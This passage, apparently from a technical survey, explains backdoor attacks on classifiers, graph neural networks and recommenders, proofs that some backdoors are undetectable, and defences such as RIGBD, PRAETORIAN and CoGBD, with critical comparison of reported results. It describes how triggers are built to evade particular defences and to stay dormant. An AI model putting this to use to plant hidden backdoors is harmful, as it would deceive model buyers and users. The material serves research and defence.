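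$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, while training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. The attacker chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

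$$\cos\big(2\pi(z+\tfrac12)\big) = -\cos(2\pi z)$$

Every term changes sign, so the whole sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite label.

To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to tell the specially drawn vectors from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can do this if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The attacker only needs to tamper with the random numbers, and can use the correct training data and follow the training algorithm exactly. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can easily steal the key by subtracting one from the other, and then reuse it.

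Collins and colleagues built this backdoor with standard Python libraries. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key changed 86.9% of predictions in the first version and 99.8% after the researchers adjusted one parameter. None of their six statistical tests found a difference between the models. The tests also found no difference between two clean models, which suggests that they don't raise false alarms but doesn't show that they could detect a backdoor. The inputs had at most 128 dimensions, and the hardness results don't guarantee security at any particular size.

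*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers. The attacker makes a small change to the weights and hides it under random noise. Assuming that sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard to solve, the paper proves that the resulting model is hard to distinguish from a clean model with the same kind of noise added. A defender with the original weights would still see immediately that they had changed.

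On one image dataset, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 8 points. An eight-point loss would be obvious to anyone who knew the original accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test could still raise suspicion about some of these models. These results are consistent with the theorem, which compares the backdoored model with a noisy one as the network's layers grow.

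### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a white-box result that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. It covers a large class of deep feedforward networks, which pass an input through a series of layers, under three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of random numbers from a normal distribution. The matrix has far fewer rows than columns and stays fixed during training.
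- The remaining layers, written together as $g$, can stretch or shrink the distance between two vectors only by limited factors.
- The inputs consist of whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixel values of an image.

The attacker picks a random vector $z$ whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$g\big(A(x+z)\big) = g(Ax+Az) \approx g(Ax)$$

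The owner of $z$ can therefore change every entry of an input by one and still get almost the same output. If lattice problems are hard, nobody else can efficiently find any two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Unlike with the backdoors described so far, the owner can't choose a target class. The change could still cause harm if it should have altered the output, for example if it turns a harmless input into a suspicious one but the output stays almost the same.

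The undetectability guarantee doesn't depend on lattice problems. If $A$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, a test's chance of flagging a backdoored model exceeds its chance of flagging an honest one by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 rows and a million columns, this is about one percentage point. This difference is small but not negligible by cryptographic standards, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test nearly achieves it. The test sums the squares of the first-layer weights, and this sum tends to be slightly smaller when the attacker has forced $Az$ towards zero.

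The demonstration on images of clothing used a matrix with 256 rows and 784 columns. At this size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance. The network also produced vectors instead of class labels. A classifier's last layer usually reduces many numbers to a few, so very different vectors can produce the same output, which would break the second condition.

None of these proofs is about GNNs. The signature construction works with any classifier, so an attacker could in principle add a signature checker to a GNN if its input had room for a signature. The white-box results are harder to apply because a GNN normally trains its first-layer weights instead of leaving them random, and averaging can give two different neighbourhoods the same vector. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectability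 is possible for models in general.

The proofs also assume an attacker who builds the finished model or controls its random numbers. An attacker who only poisons data has much less control, because the company's own software sets the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way are probably detectable, since existing defenses look for the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a model's internal representations.

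## Traces that reveal a dormant backdoor

A defender who has the poisoned training graph can search it for triggers and false labels while the backdoor is dormant. Each of the first defences looked for one property of the triggers, which later attacks removed.

### Links between dissimilar nodes

Pruning relies on homophily. When Dai and colleagues poisoned 2,400 nodes in OGB-arxiv, pruning cut GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%. It was less effective against random subgraphs, cutting the ASR of one version of SBA from 70.8% to 31.2%. When the researchers also discarded the labels of the nodes at either end of each deleted edge, since some of those labels were probably false, the ASR fell to 15.3% for SBA and 0.04% for GTA.

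Pruning also deletes legitimate edges, so it can reduce accuracy even when nobody has attacked. On an unpoisoned graph, it lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2%.

UGBA resists pruning because the edges within each trigger, and the edge attaching it to the victim node, must join nodes with similar features. Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes therefore removes many ordinary edges before it reaches the trigger. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that pruning reduced UGBA's attack success rate on OGB-arxiv only from 98.8% to 93.1%.

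GNNGuard, a general defence against tampering with graphs, gives dissimilar neighbours less weight instead of deleting their edges. Yang and colleagues found that on OGB-arxiv, GNNGuard cut GTA's attack success rate to 1.1% but left UGBA's at 97.7%. On the two smaller citation networks, UGBA's rate fell to 13% or less.

### Nodes unlike the rest of the graph

Two linked nodes can resemble each other and still both be unusual. In outlier detection, the defender searches for such nodes with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds common patterns well, so the defender treats nodes with large reconstruction errors as unusual and removes them.

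UGBA's triggers resemble the nodes they are attached to but not nodes in general, so they can be detected as outliers. On Cora, *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports an attack success rate of 98.9% for UGBA after pruning but 0.03% after outlier detection. DPGBA removes this trace by using triggers that imitate the overall distribution of real nodes, and its attack success rate on Cora was still 94.3% after outlier detection.

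A trigger that passes the newer test may fail the older one. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* measured the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, the average was 0.83 for clean nodes and 0.80 for UGBA's trigger nodes, but only 0.09 for DPGBA's. Pruning cut DPGBA's attack success rate (ASR) on that graph from 96.8% to 0.16%. But pruning doesn't reliably stop DPGBA. On Flickr, its trigger nodes were also unlike their neighbours, yet its ASR after pruning was 91.7%. The other paper reported an ASR of 90.5% after pruning, even on OGB-arxiv.

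### False labels

Clean-label attacks leave no false labels to find, because the attacker adds triggers only to nodes that already belong to the target class. Several attacks worked poorly under this restriction, as described earlier, but others succeed.

Yang and colleagues made clean-label versions of the UGBA and DPGBA attacks, using 10 victim nodes with one trigger node each. The attack success rate was 92.2% for UGBA and 53.7% for DPGBA. A company could therefore train a backdoored model even after confirming that every label in its training graph was correct.

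### Predictions that depend on a single link

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* introduces RIGBD, a defence that detects triggers by their effect on the model's predictions rather than their appearance. If a node gets its predicted label only because of a trigger, deleting the link to the trigger should change the prediction sharply, as it did in the earlier averaging fraud detector. Deleting one link from a clean node usually changes the prediction little, because the node's other neighbours provide similar evidence.

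Deleting links one at a time is slow on large graphs, and it fails if two links join the trigger to its victim, because either is enough to keep the label. RIGBD therefore deletes many links at once, at random:

1. The defender trains a GNN on the poisoned graph, so that it learns the backdoor. Its layers leave out each node's own features.
2. The defender makes $K$ copies of the graph and deletes each edge in each copy with probability $\beta$. The main experiments use $K=20$ and $\beta=0.5$.
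3. Each node $i$ gets the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\,p_i^{k}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the model's prediction on the full graph and $p_i^{k}$ its prediction on copy $k$. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are the same and grows as they move apart.

4. The defender ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the top node's label as the target class $y_t$. Going down the list, the defender stops at the first two consecutive nodes with other labels. The nodes above that point form the set of suspects, $S$.
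5. The defender trains a new GNN to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in S}\log f(v_i)_{y_t}+\sum_{i\notin S}\ell\big(f(v_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f(v_i)_{y_t}$ is the probability that the new model gives to the target class. The first sum falls as the model becomes less confident that the suspects belong there. The suspects still carry their triggers, so the model learns not to treat a trigger as evidence for the target class.

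Three theorems support the method. The first says that random deletion leaves a clean node's expected representation after one layer (before the ReLU step) unchanged. The second limits how far a single copy can stray from that expectation:

$$\Pr\big(\|h_i^{k}-\mathbb{E}[h_i]\|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2M\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^{k}\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right)$$

Here $d_i^k$ is the number of neighbours that node $i$ keeps in copy $k$, $M$ is the number of features, $B$ is the limit on their size, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The bound shrinks as $d_i^k$ grows, so clean nodes with many neighbours should have steadier representations.

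Under the third theorem, a single link between the trigger and its victim disappears from $K\beta$ copies on average, or 10 of the 20. The chance that it survives in all 20 is about one in a million. With three links, a copy loses the trigger only if all three disappear, which happens in one copy in eight. About 7% of such victims would keep at least one link to the trigger in every copy.

None of the theorems proves that a poisoned node's prediction changes sharply when the trigger disappears. The averaging argument behind the first theorem also applies to poisoned nodes, so the evidence that the score separates poisoned nodes from clean ones comes from experiments. On Cora, nodes poisoned by UGBA had an average score of 12.7, while clean nodes with one to three neighbours averaged between 0.5 and 0.7. The gap was narrower on Wisconsin, a graph whose linked nodes tend to differ, where poisoned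 nodes averaged 6.1 and clean nodes with two neighbours averaged 1.9.

On OGB-arxiv, the RIGBD defence detected between 85% and 96% of the poisoned nodes, depending on the attack, and between 90% and 96% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. Across three attacks and six graphs, the attack success rate after the defence never exceeded 0.34%. On clean OGB-arxiv, the defence lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 65.5%.

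Most of RIGBD's protection seems to come from its last step. In one test with only two copies and a 10% deletion rate, RIGBD found just 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, yet the ASR fell to 1.86%. Removing those same nodes and training normally left the ASR at about 80%.

### Triggers that exert too much influence

Yang and colleagues start from the requirement that a trigger must change its victim's prediction. Let $\Delta(T)$ be the change that a trigger $T$ causes in the victim's class scores. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, divides this change into two parts:

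$$\Delta(T)=EI(T)+IC(T)$$

External influence, $EI$, is the sum of the changes that each trigger node causes alone. Internal correlation, $IC$, is the extra change the nodes cause by acting together. If each of two trigger nodes raises the target score by 1 alone but together they raise it by 5, then $EI$ is 2 and $IC$ is 3.

They prove that if the total change has size at least $\Theta$, at least one of its two parts has size at least $\Theta/2$. This follows directly, because two vectors that are both shorter than $\Theta/2$ can't add up to one of length $\Theta$. It holds for any division of the change into two parts, so the theorem alone doesn't make triggers detectable. The harder problem is measuring the two parts without knowing where the trigger is, so PRAETORIAN uses a substitute for each.

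For external influence, it hides one node's features and measures how much the predictions for that node's neighbours change. For internal correlation, it hides a node's features and asks an autoencoder to rebuild them from the surrounding nodes. If $x_i$ are the true features and $x_i'$ the rebuilt ones, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\big)^{3}}$$

PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are unusually easy to rebuild, whereas outlier detection flags nodes that are hard to rebuild. A trigger node can be easy to rebuild because, when it is hidden, its appearance can be inferred from the other nodes in the trigger.

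To check the substitute scores, the researchers took 1,000 three-node triggers whose positions they knew and calculated the exact external and internal parts by switching on every combination of trigger nodes. The rank correlation with the exact values was 0.66 for the external score and 0.61 for the internal score, so both scores are informative but far from exact.

PRAETORIAN adds the two scores, giving more weight to whichever detects more suspicious nodes, and passes the result along the edges to the labelled nodes. It ranks those nodes and cuts the ranking at the largest gap among the top 10%. If at least five nodes above the cut share a label, it treats that label as a possible target class and searches around those nodes for the trigger nodes. It then removes the detected victims and triggers from the normal training data and trains the new model to give them some other label.

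The defence cut the average attack success rate across four attacks and four graphs from 85.0% to 0.55%, and the highest remaining rate was 3.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, which was 0.62 percentage points below models trained on unpoisoned graphs and about a point above the undefended backdoored models. The defence found 94.6% of the victim nodes and 91.2% of the trigger nodes, and fewer than 2% of the nodes it flagged were clean.

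Neither score is enough by itself. On OGB-arxiv, using only the internal score left GTA with an attack success rate of 96.0%, because GTA often relies on a single powerful node. Using only the external score left DPGBA with a rate of 92.7%, because the other trigger nodes can keep the predicted label unchanged when the defender hides one of them.

As with RIGBD, finding the poisoned nodes was not enough to stop the attack. When Yang and colleagues removed the detected nodes and retrained normally, the average ASR was 66.1%. The undetected triggers presumably planted the backdoor again, and some triggers work partly by imitation, even on models without a backdoor.

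### Attacks designed against PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. One attacker had a full copy of the defence and optimised DPGBA's triggers to evade it. The defence still reduced the attack success rate to zero, but clean accuracy was only 68.1%, compared with about 84% for an ordinary model on Cora. Attacks with several target classes succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

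PRAETORIAN was weaker against single-node triggers attached to correctly labelled victims. An autoencoder can't reconstruct a single-node trigger from other trigger nodes, and hiding the trigger changes the victim's prediction only a little because the victim already belongs to the target class. When the attacker poisoned 10 nodes, PRAETORIAN found only 26% of DPGBA's trigger nodes, and the ASR after the defence was 18.1%. With 40 poisoned nodes, it found about 60% of the trigger nodes and the ASR fell to 0.4%.

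Another attack made the trigger nodes irregular and spread their influence over many nodes. On Cora, some versions kept an attack success rate above 80% after PRAETORIAN was applied, and some of these barely reduced clean accuracy. These versions needed many extra nodes, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a simple check on how many links each node has might expose them. A company that ran PRAETORIAN without such a check would be vulnerable to them.

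The defence requires five suspicious nodes with the same label, which prevents many false alarms. On unpoisoned graphs, it flagged no nodes in Cora or Flickr and about three in OGB-arxiv. But an attack that produces fewer than five such nodes would escape detection. When the researchers raised the requirement to 11, the average ASR on Cora rose to 46%, because some attacks there poisoned only 10 nodes.

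### Conflicting results for RIGBD

Three papers report very different results for RIGBD. Averaged over the three attacks and four graphs common to all three, the ASR after RIGBD was about 0.01% in RIGBD's own paper, 5% in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* and 65% in the paper by Yang and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD needs a large number of poisoned nodes. When they cut the number from 40 to 10 for UGBA, the ASR after the defence rose from 0.4% to 92.4%, although they also changed a pruning threshold. The table gives ASRs after RIGBD, in percent, for only Flickr and OGB-arxiv. All three papers poisoned the same number of nodes on these datasets (160 and 565, respectively), so that number can't explain differences between their results.

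| Attack and graph | *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Flickr | 0.00 | 0.00 | 44.66 |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01 | 0.00 | 94.64 |
| UGBA, Flickr | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 0.00 | 9.81 | 85.66 |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.00 | 0.02 | 61.48 |

The number of poisoned nodes can't explain these differences, or the difference for DPGBA on Cora. With 10 poisoned nodes, *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports an attack success rate of 0.05% after the defence, while Yang and colleagues report 75.5%.

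Their other explanation is that several links join the trigger to its victim, so random deletion seldom removes them all. This could account for DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, where they found three links per victim. But they report that DPGBA used only one link on Cora, and that GTA used a single trigger node per victim on OGB-arxiv. On this explanation, RIGBD should have done well in both cases, but it did badly.

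The most likely remaining causes are differences in how the researchers trained the attacks and configured RIGBD. Yang and colleagues tuned the attacks to be strong and chose each defence's settings by its performance on validation data. If they measured that performance by clean accuracy, they may have chosen settings under which RIGBD detected little, because clean accuracy barely reflects the attack success rate. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by running every defence on the same saved set of poisoned graphs.

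The third paper proposes a competing method, but its results for RIGBD are much closer to RIGBD's own. This suggests that RIGBD usually works against subgraph triggers, though not as well as its designers reported. The third paper doesn't test PRAETORIAN, so the 0.55% figure has no similar outside check.

### Triggers without new links

A feature-based trigger changes only the victim node's own features, so deleting edges can't remove it. RIGBD also leaves each node's own features out of its averages, so in a two-layer model the trigger can affect its own node's prediction only by passing to a neighbour and back. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* tested RIGBD against SPEAR, a feature-based attack, and the attack success rate after the defence ranged from 62% on Cora to almost 100% on Flickr.

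The paper proposes a defence called CoGBD, which looks for nodes that differ from their neighbours. It defines the feature-based homophily of a node $v$ as

$$\mathcal{H}(v)=\mathrm{sim}\big(x_v,\ \mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u:u\in\mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)$$

which is the similarity between the node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. Its Theorem 1 says that any effective backdoor attack makes this value lower, on average, for poisoned nodes than for clean ones. The measurements agree for all four attacks, but the gap varies widely. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's victims averaged 0.09 and clean nodes 0.81. On Flickr the two averages were 0.31 and 0.32, so the similarity alone would hardly separate them.

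"Any effective attack" may also be too broad a claim. To support it, the paper shows that a trigger must push the victim's representation towards the target class. In a clean-label attack, the victim and most of its neighbours may already belong to that class, so the push could make them more alike. The paper assumes that the attacker gives the victims a false label, and it doesn't test clean-label attacks.

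CoGBD trains an autoencoder to rebuild both a node's features $x_i$ and its neighbours' combined features $m_i$. It ranks nodes by the error

$$e_i=\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2+\lambda_1\|m_i-\hat{m}_i\|^2+\lambda_2\|x_i-\hat{m}_i\|^2$$

where hats mark the rebuilt versions. The third term is large when a node differs from what the autoencoder expects of its neighbourhood. The defender treats the top 3% of nodes as suspects, cuts the links of suspected triggers and lowers the model's confidence in the labels of suspected victims.

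With a 3% cut, the defence flags roughly 4,000 of the about 135,000 training nodes in OGB-arxiv. SPEAR poisoned only 565, so at least six in seven flagged nodes must be unpoisoned. CoGBD limits the damage by weighting nodes according to their reconstruction error. Without these weights, clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv under GTA fell from 65.1% to 60.5%. In the paper's text, a higher suspicion score means a larger error, but the printed formula gives the opposite, so anyone implementing the method would need to check the sign.

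With CoGBD, SPEAR's attack success rate was 7.3% on PubMed and zero on the other three graphs. The subgraph attacks' success rates never exceeded 2.9%. CoGBD was the only defence in this comparison that worked against both kinds of trigger on every graph.

### Disagreement between models

A defender can also train several models and look for inputs on which they disagree. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, do this with a mixture of experts, a model made of many smaller networks and a router that assigns each input to some of them. They trained one with 48 GNN experts on OGB-arxiv poisoned by UGBA. About a fifth of the experts largely failed to learn the backdoor, with an ASR below 20%, but an ordinary router sent fewer than 20% of the triggered nodes to these experts.

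The RGMoE defence trains its experts to rely on different neighbours, so that a trigger is less likely to corrupt all their predictions. It measures how far the experts' predictions for a node differ from their average. Where they differ widely, it trains the router to give less weight to the majority's predictions and more to the minority's. The router applies this weighting at prediction time, so the defender doesn't have to identify every poisoned training node. The method would not help against a trigger that every expert had learned, because they would all predict the same wrong label.

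### Whole graphs and guaranteed protection

These defences concern node classification, where the triggers sit inside one large training graph. In graph classification, each poisoned example is a separate graph. A defender can use an explanation method to estimate which part of a graph most affects the model's prediction. In a poisoned graph this part may be the trigger, so a pattern that recurs in the explanations for one class would be suspicious.

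A repeated subgraph would not be conclusive evidence of a backdoor, because a single group of atoms can make a molecule toxic. Attacks such as GTA also reduce this repetition by giving each graph its own trigger. Yang and colleagues think PRAETORIAN could work on whole graphs if it measured the influence of subgraphs instead of single nodes, but they haven't tested this.

In their original paper on GNN backdoors, Zhang and colleagues adapted a certified defence called randomised smoothing and found that it worked in some cases but not others. The defender classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes a majority vote. No trigger up to a certain size can change the result of that vote.

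An invented example shows why the guaranteed trigger size tends to be small. Suppose there are two labels, and each copy has a 10% chance of keeping the information about any pair of nodes. On the clean graph, 90% of the copies vote for the correct label. A trigger that rewires three nodes changes at most three pairs, and at most 27% of the copies keep at least one of them. Even if all those copies switched to the wrong label, the correct label would keep at least 63% of the vote. A four-node trigger changes up to six pairs and can affect 47% of the copies, which could leave the correct label with only 43%, so the guarantee covers triggers of at most three nodes.

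If each copy kept less information, the guarantee would cover larger triggers, but the copies would be harder to classify. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* tested smoothing by edge deletion against DPGBA on Cora. With 80% of the edges deleted, the attack success rate was still 35.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.3% without the defence to 66.3%.

### A buyer who has only the model

The defences need different kinds of access. In the table, trigger recovery is the method by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues described earlier, which searches a model for patterns that activate its backdoor.

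| Defence | Poisoned training graph | Supplied model | Input that contains a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, outlier detection | Can search it | Not needed | Can search it |
| RIGBD, PRAETORIAN, CoGBD, RGMoE | Required, with its labels | Not used | Not needed |
| Trigger recovery | Not needed | Required, including its internal vectors | Not needed |
| Randomised smoothing | Not needed | Required, but only its predictions | Applied to every input |

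The methods with the best results train new models on the poisoned graph instead of examining the original model's weights. A company that buys a finished model and never sees the training graph therefore can't use them directly.

The buyer can still screen the graphs the model receives in use. Pruning and outlier detection work at this stage, with the same weaknesses against UGBA and DPGBA. The buyer could also adapt RIGBD by deleting some of an account's links at random and checking whether the model's prediction changes. This needs no access to the weights. But RIGBD sets its threshold using the labels in the poisoned training graph, so the buyer would have to choose a threshold from the scores of trusted accounts. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* leaves detection during use to future work.

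False alarms would be a practical problem. If the threshold flagged one clean account in a thousand, a company with a million accounts would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find ten real triggers. The check would also miss feature-based triggers, and it could find a trigger only after someone had used it.

To find a backdoor before anyone uses it, the buyer has to examine the model itself. Trigger recovery can do this if the buyer has some clean graphs, but it may return an ordinary adversarial example instead, and the undetectability proofs show that no efficient test would work for some kinds of model. Smoothing doesn't require finding the backdoor, because its guarantee holds even if someone has tampered with the weights. However, a model the seller trained on complete graphs may misclassify many of the heavily thinned graphs that smoothing uses.

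A buyer who can obtain the training graph would do better to train a new model on it with one of the stronger defences. This would discard anything the seller had hidden in the original weights, so the defence would only have to handle poison in the data.

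## Backdoors in recommendation and knowledge-graph link prediction

A GNN can predict which films a user will like, or which facts are missing from a knowledge graph, by scoring links that aren't yet in the graph. In a film recommender, these links join users to films. In a knowledge graph, they join two entities, such as a drug and a disease, and each link has a type, called a relation, such as "treats".

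Recommenders and knowledge-graph link predictors usually output a ranked list. A recommender might show a user the ten films with the highest scores, while a knowledge-graph model lists the most likely answers to a question. When the trigger is absent, a perfectly dormant backdoor would leave every list in the same order as a model without the backdoor. When the trigger appears, the backdoor moves the attacker's film into the top ten for chosen users, or ranks a false answer above the true one.

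Ranked lists make dormancy harder to measure. Many papers report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one. Suppose a shop sells 40,000 items, and a backdoor fills a customer's top ten with unwanted products even when its trigger is absent. Those products now outscore everything the customer does want, but they are only ten of about 40,000 absent links, so the customer's AUC falls by at most 0.025 percentage points. An unchanged AUC is therefore weak evidence that the lists people see are unchanged.

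### How LightGCN ranks items

LightGCN, a GNN designed for recommendation in 2020, works on a graph that joins users to the items they have bought, rated or visited. Each user and each item starts with a vector, which training adjusts. A layer then computes a new vector for every node from its neighbours:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}$$

Here $d_u$ is the number of edges at node $u$. The formula uses degree normalisation, as in the graph convolutional network above, but leaves out the weight matrices, the ReLU step and the node's own previous vector. The final vector $h_v$ is the sum of the node's vectors from successive layers. The score $\hat r_{ui}$ of item $i$ for user $u$ measures how similar their final vectors are, usually as the inner product $h_u\cdot h_i$.

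Training compares an item $i$ that the user chose with an item $j$ that the user didn't choose. The loss, called Bayesian personalised ranking, is

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r_{ui} - \hat r_{uj}\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

plus a penalty on large vectors. If the chosen item leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13. Only the difference between the scores counts, so the model learns an order and not a rating.

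### A single fake user

Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, built a backdoor on this kind of recommender. The attacker wants to promote 20 items to a chosen group of target users. The trigger is one fake user linked to all 20 items, with a vector that a small network generates from the average of the items' own vectors. The attacker trains this generator and the recommender together on the loss

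$$L = \alpha L_{\mathrm{trigger}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{limit}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{rec}}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the ordinary ranking loss. $L_{\mathrm{trigger}}$ has the same form but applies when the fake user is present. It pushes the promoted items above competing items of the same kind in the target users' rankings.

Those two terms alone would leave a trace. Training would push the competing items away from the target users, and because any item of that kind may be the promoted one later, the whole category would sink in their lists before the attacker did anything. $L_{\mathrm{limit}}$ counteracts this by keeping items of that kind above unrelated items for the target users:

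$$L_{\mathrm{limit}} = \sum_{t,p,n} -\ln\sigma\big(\hat r_{tp}-\hat r_{tn}\big)$$

Here $t$ is a target user, $p$ an item of the promoted kind and $n$ an unrelated item. The published formula also includes the penalty on large vectors. Without the term above, the category's exposure to target users before activation was 22% to 49% lower than in a clean recommender, depending on the dataset. With it, exposure was 5% to 16% lower. This remaining gap is the reverse of leakage, because the dormant model gives slightly less exposure to the kind of item it will later promote.

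The experiments used check-ins from Gowalla, book ratings from Amazon, business reviews from Yelp and film ratings from MovieLens. Each dataset had between 21,000 and 53,000 users. The table gives percentages. The hit rate measures how well the top 20 recommendations match what users chose. The paper doesn't name the measure behind its figures for the honest and dormant models, but they appear to be hit rates too.

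| Dataset | Hit rate, honest | Hit rate, dormant | Hit rate, activated | Target users reached | Promoted items' share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 34.1 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 100 | 71 |
| Gowalla | 53.2 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 99 | 92 |
| Amazon | 20.1 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 99 | 87 |
| MovieLens | 76.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 100 | 89 |

The paper states its main result in two different ways. According to the abstract, promoted items reach at least 50% exposure for 99% of target users, but in the list of contributions they reach at least half of the target users in 99% of cases, which is a much weaker result. The figures fit the abstract better, because the success rate is a share of target users and promoted items fill most of those users' top ten recommendations.

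According to the abstract, recommendation quality also falls by about 5%. The hit rate fell by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Relative to the recommender without the backdoor, that was a drop of 4% to 6% on three datasets but 15% on Amazon, and about half of the Amazon drop was already present while the backdoor was dormant.

### Fake accounts and control of training

Older attacks on recommenders, known as shilling, use many fake users and take effect as soon as the platform includes those users. The simplest attack in the comparison added fake users equal to 20% of the real ones, or about 6,000 on Gowalla, and reached only 19% to 27% of target users. The strongest, AutoAttack, used 10% fake users and reached 81% to 87% of target users, but it lowered the hit rate by 26% to 31% relative to the unattacked recommender.

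The attack by Li, Jin and colleagues uses one fake user instead of thousands, but it relies on control of the training run. They train the recommender themselves, with two loss terms that no platform would include, whereas a shilling attacker only adds accounts and interactions. They call LightGCN a surrogate, meaning a stand-in for the victim's model, but they don't report planting the backdoor in a recommender that someone else trained normally.

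There is a second difficulty with the fake user's vector. LightGCN learns nothing except the starting vectors, so it has no weights in which to store a detector for the trigger. With one layer, and ignoring the small change in the item's other links, connecting the fake user $u^*$ to item $i$ changes target user $t$'s score by about

$$\frac{h_t\cdot h_{u^*}^{(0)}}{\sqrt{d_{u^*}\,d_i}}$$

The fake user has 20 links. If the item has 25, the inner product in the numerator is divided by about 22. The promotion therefore works if the fake user's vector is long enough and points in roughly the same direction as the target users' vectors. A clean LightGCN would also respond to such a vector, since it does the same addition. Joint training can arrange the vectors so that the effect is larger and reaches the target users. But the paper doesn't test the fake user on a clean recommender, so its results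 can't show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor and how much from the vector itself.

An ordinary account holder can't choose this vector either. A fraudster can open an account and buy or review 20 products, but the platform then learns the account's vector from those interactions. Someone who can write a chosen vector into the live system probably has easier ways to promote a product. The attack would be more plausible against a recommender that computes vectors from profile details, which account holders can edit, but the experiments don't cover that design.

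Paid promotion is the obvious use for such a backdoor. A contractor who builds a shop's recommender could sell places in the top ten to merchants, one campaign at a time, and leave no sign of it between campaigns. The shop's chance of noticing depends mainly on having an untampered model for comparison. On Amazon, the dormant backdoor lowered the hit rate by 1.6 percentage points. If the hit rate counts users who get at least one good recommendation, its sampling error across the dataset's 52,643 users is about 0.17 points. A shop testing the new model against its old one on the same data would see that drop. On Yelp the drop was only 0.4 points, which is much closer to the sampling error.

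After the backdoor is activated, the average hit rate can hide most of the damage. The paper defines the hit rate as the share of the 20 recommended items that the user chose. That can't be right if only held-out interactions count, because MovieLens users average about 22 interactions, with about four in the test set. The figure could then hardly exceed 22%, but the paper reports 76%. The reported figure is probably the share of users with at least one hit, as in many recommendation papers. By that measure, a target user with nine promoted films in the top ten would still count as a success if one film the user chose appeared further down. If target users made up 5% of all users and had typical hit rates before the attack, the overall hit rate would fall by only about 5% even if they lost every useful recommendation. The paper doesn't give the size of the target group. A platform would do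 better to monitor sudden changes in the top ten recommendations for particular groups of users.

All of this evidence comes from offline tests on public datasets of behaviour on real services. The tests don't involve those services' own recommenders or defences against fake accounts.

### Predicting links between nodes of one kind

Backdoors in general link prediction appeared slightly earlier. *Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes its attack as the first. The trigger combines two new nodes with the two existing nodes whose link the attacker wants the model to predict. The paper motivates the attack with an online shop, where fake purchases plant the backdoor and later activate it, but its five test graphs are academic networks with one kind of node.

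Across those graphs and five link predictors, the attack made the model predict the false link about 83% of the time and lowered AUC by an average of 4.1 points. Much of that drop came from one predictor, GIC, which groups nodes into clusters. Its AUC fell by 9.9 points on average, compared with 2.7 for the other four. On one citation network, the attack on GIC succeeded every time, but the AUC dropped from 93.5% to 75.4%. A backdoor that lowers AUC this much can hardly count as dormant, which makes the perfect success rate less impressive.

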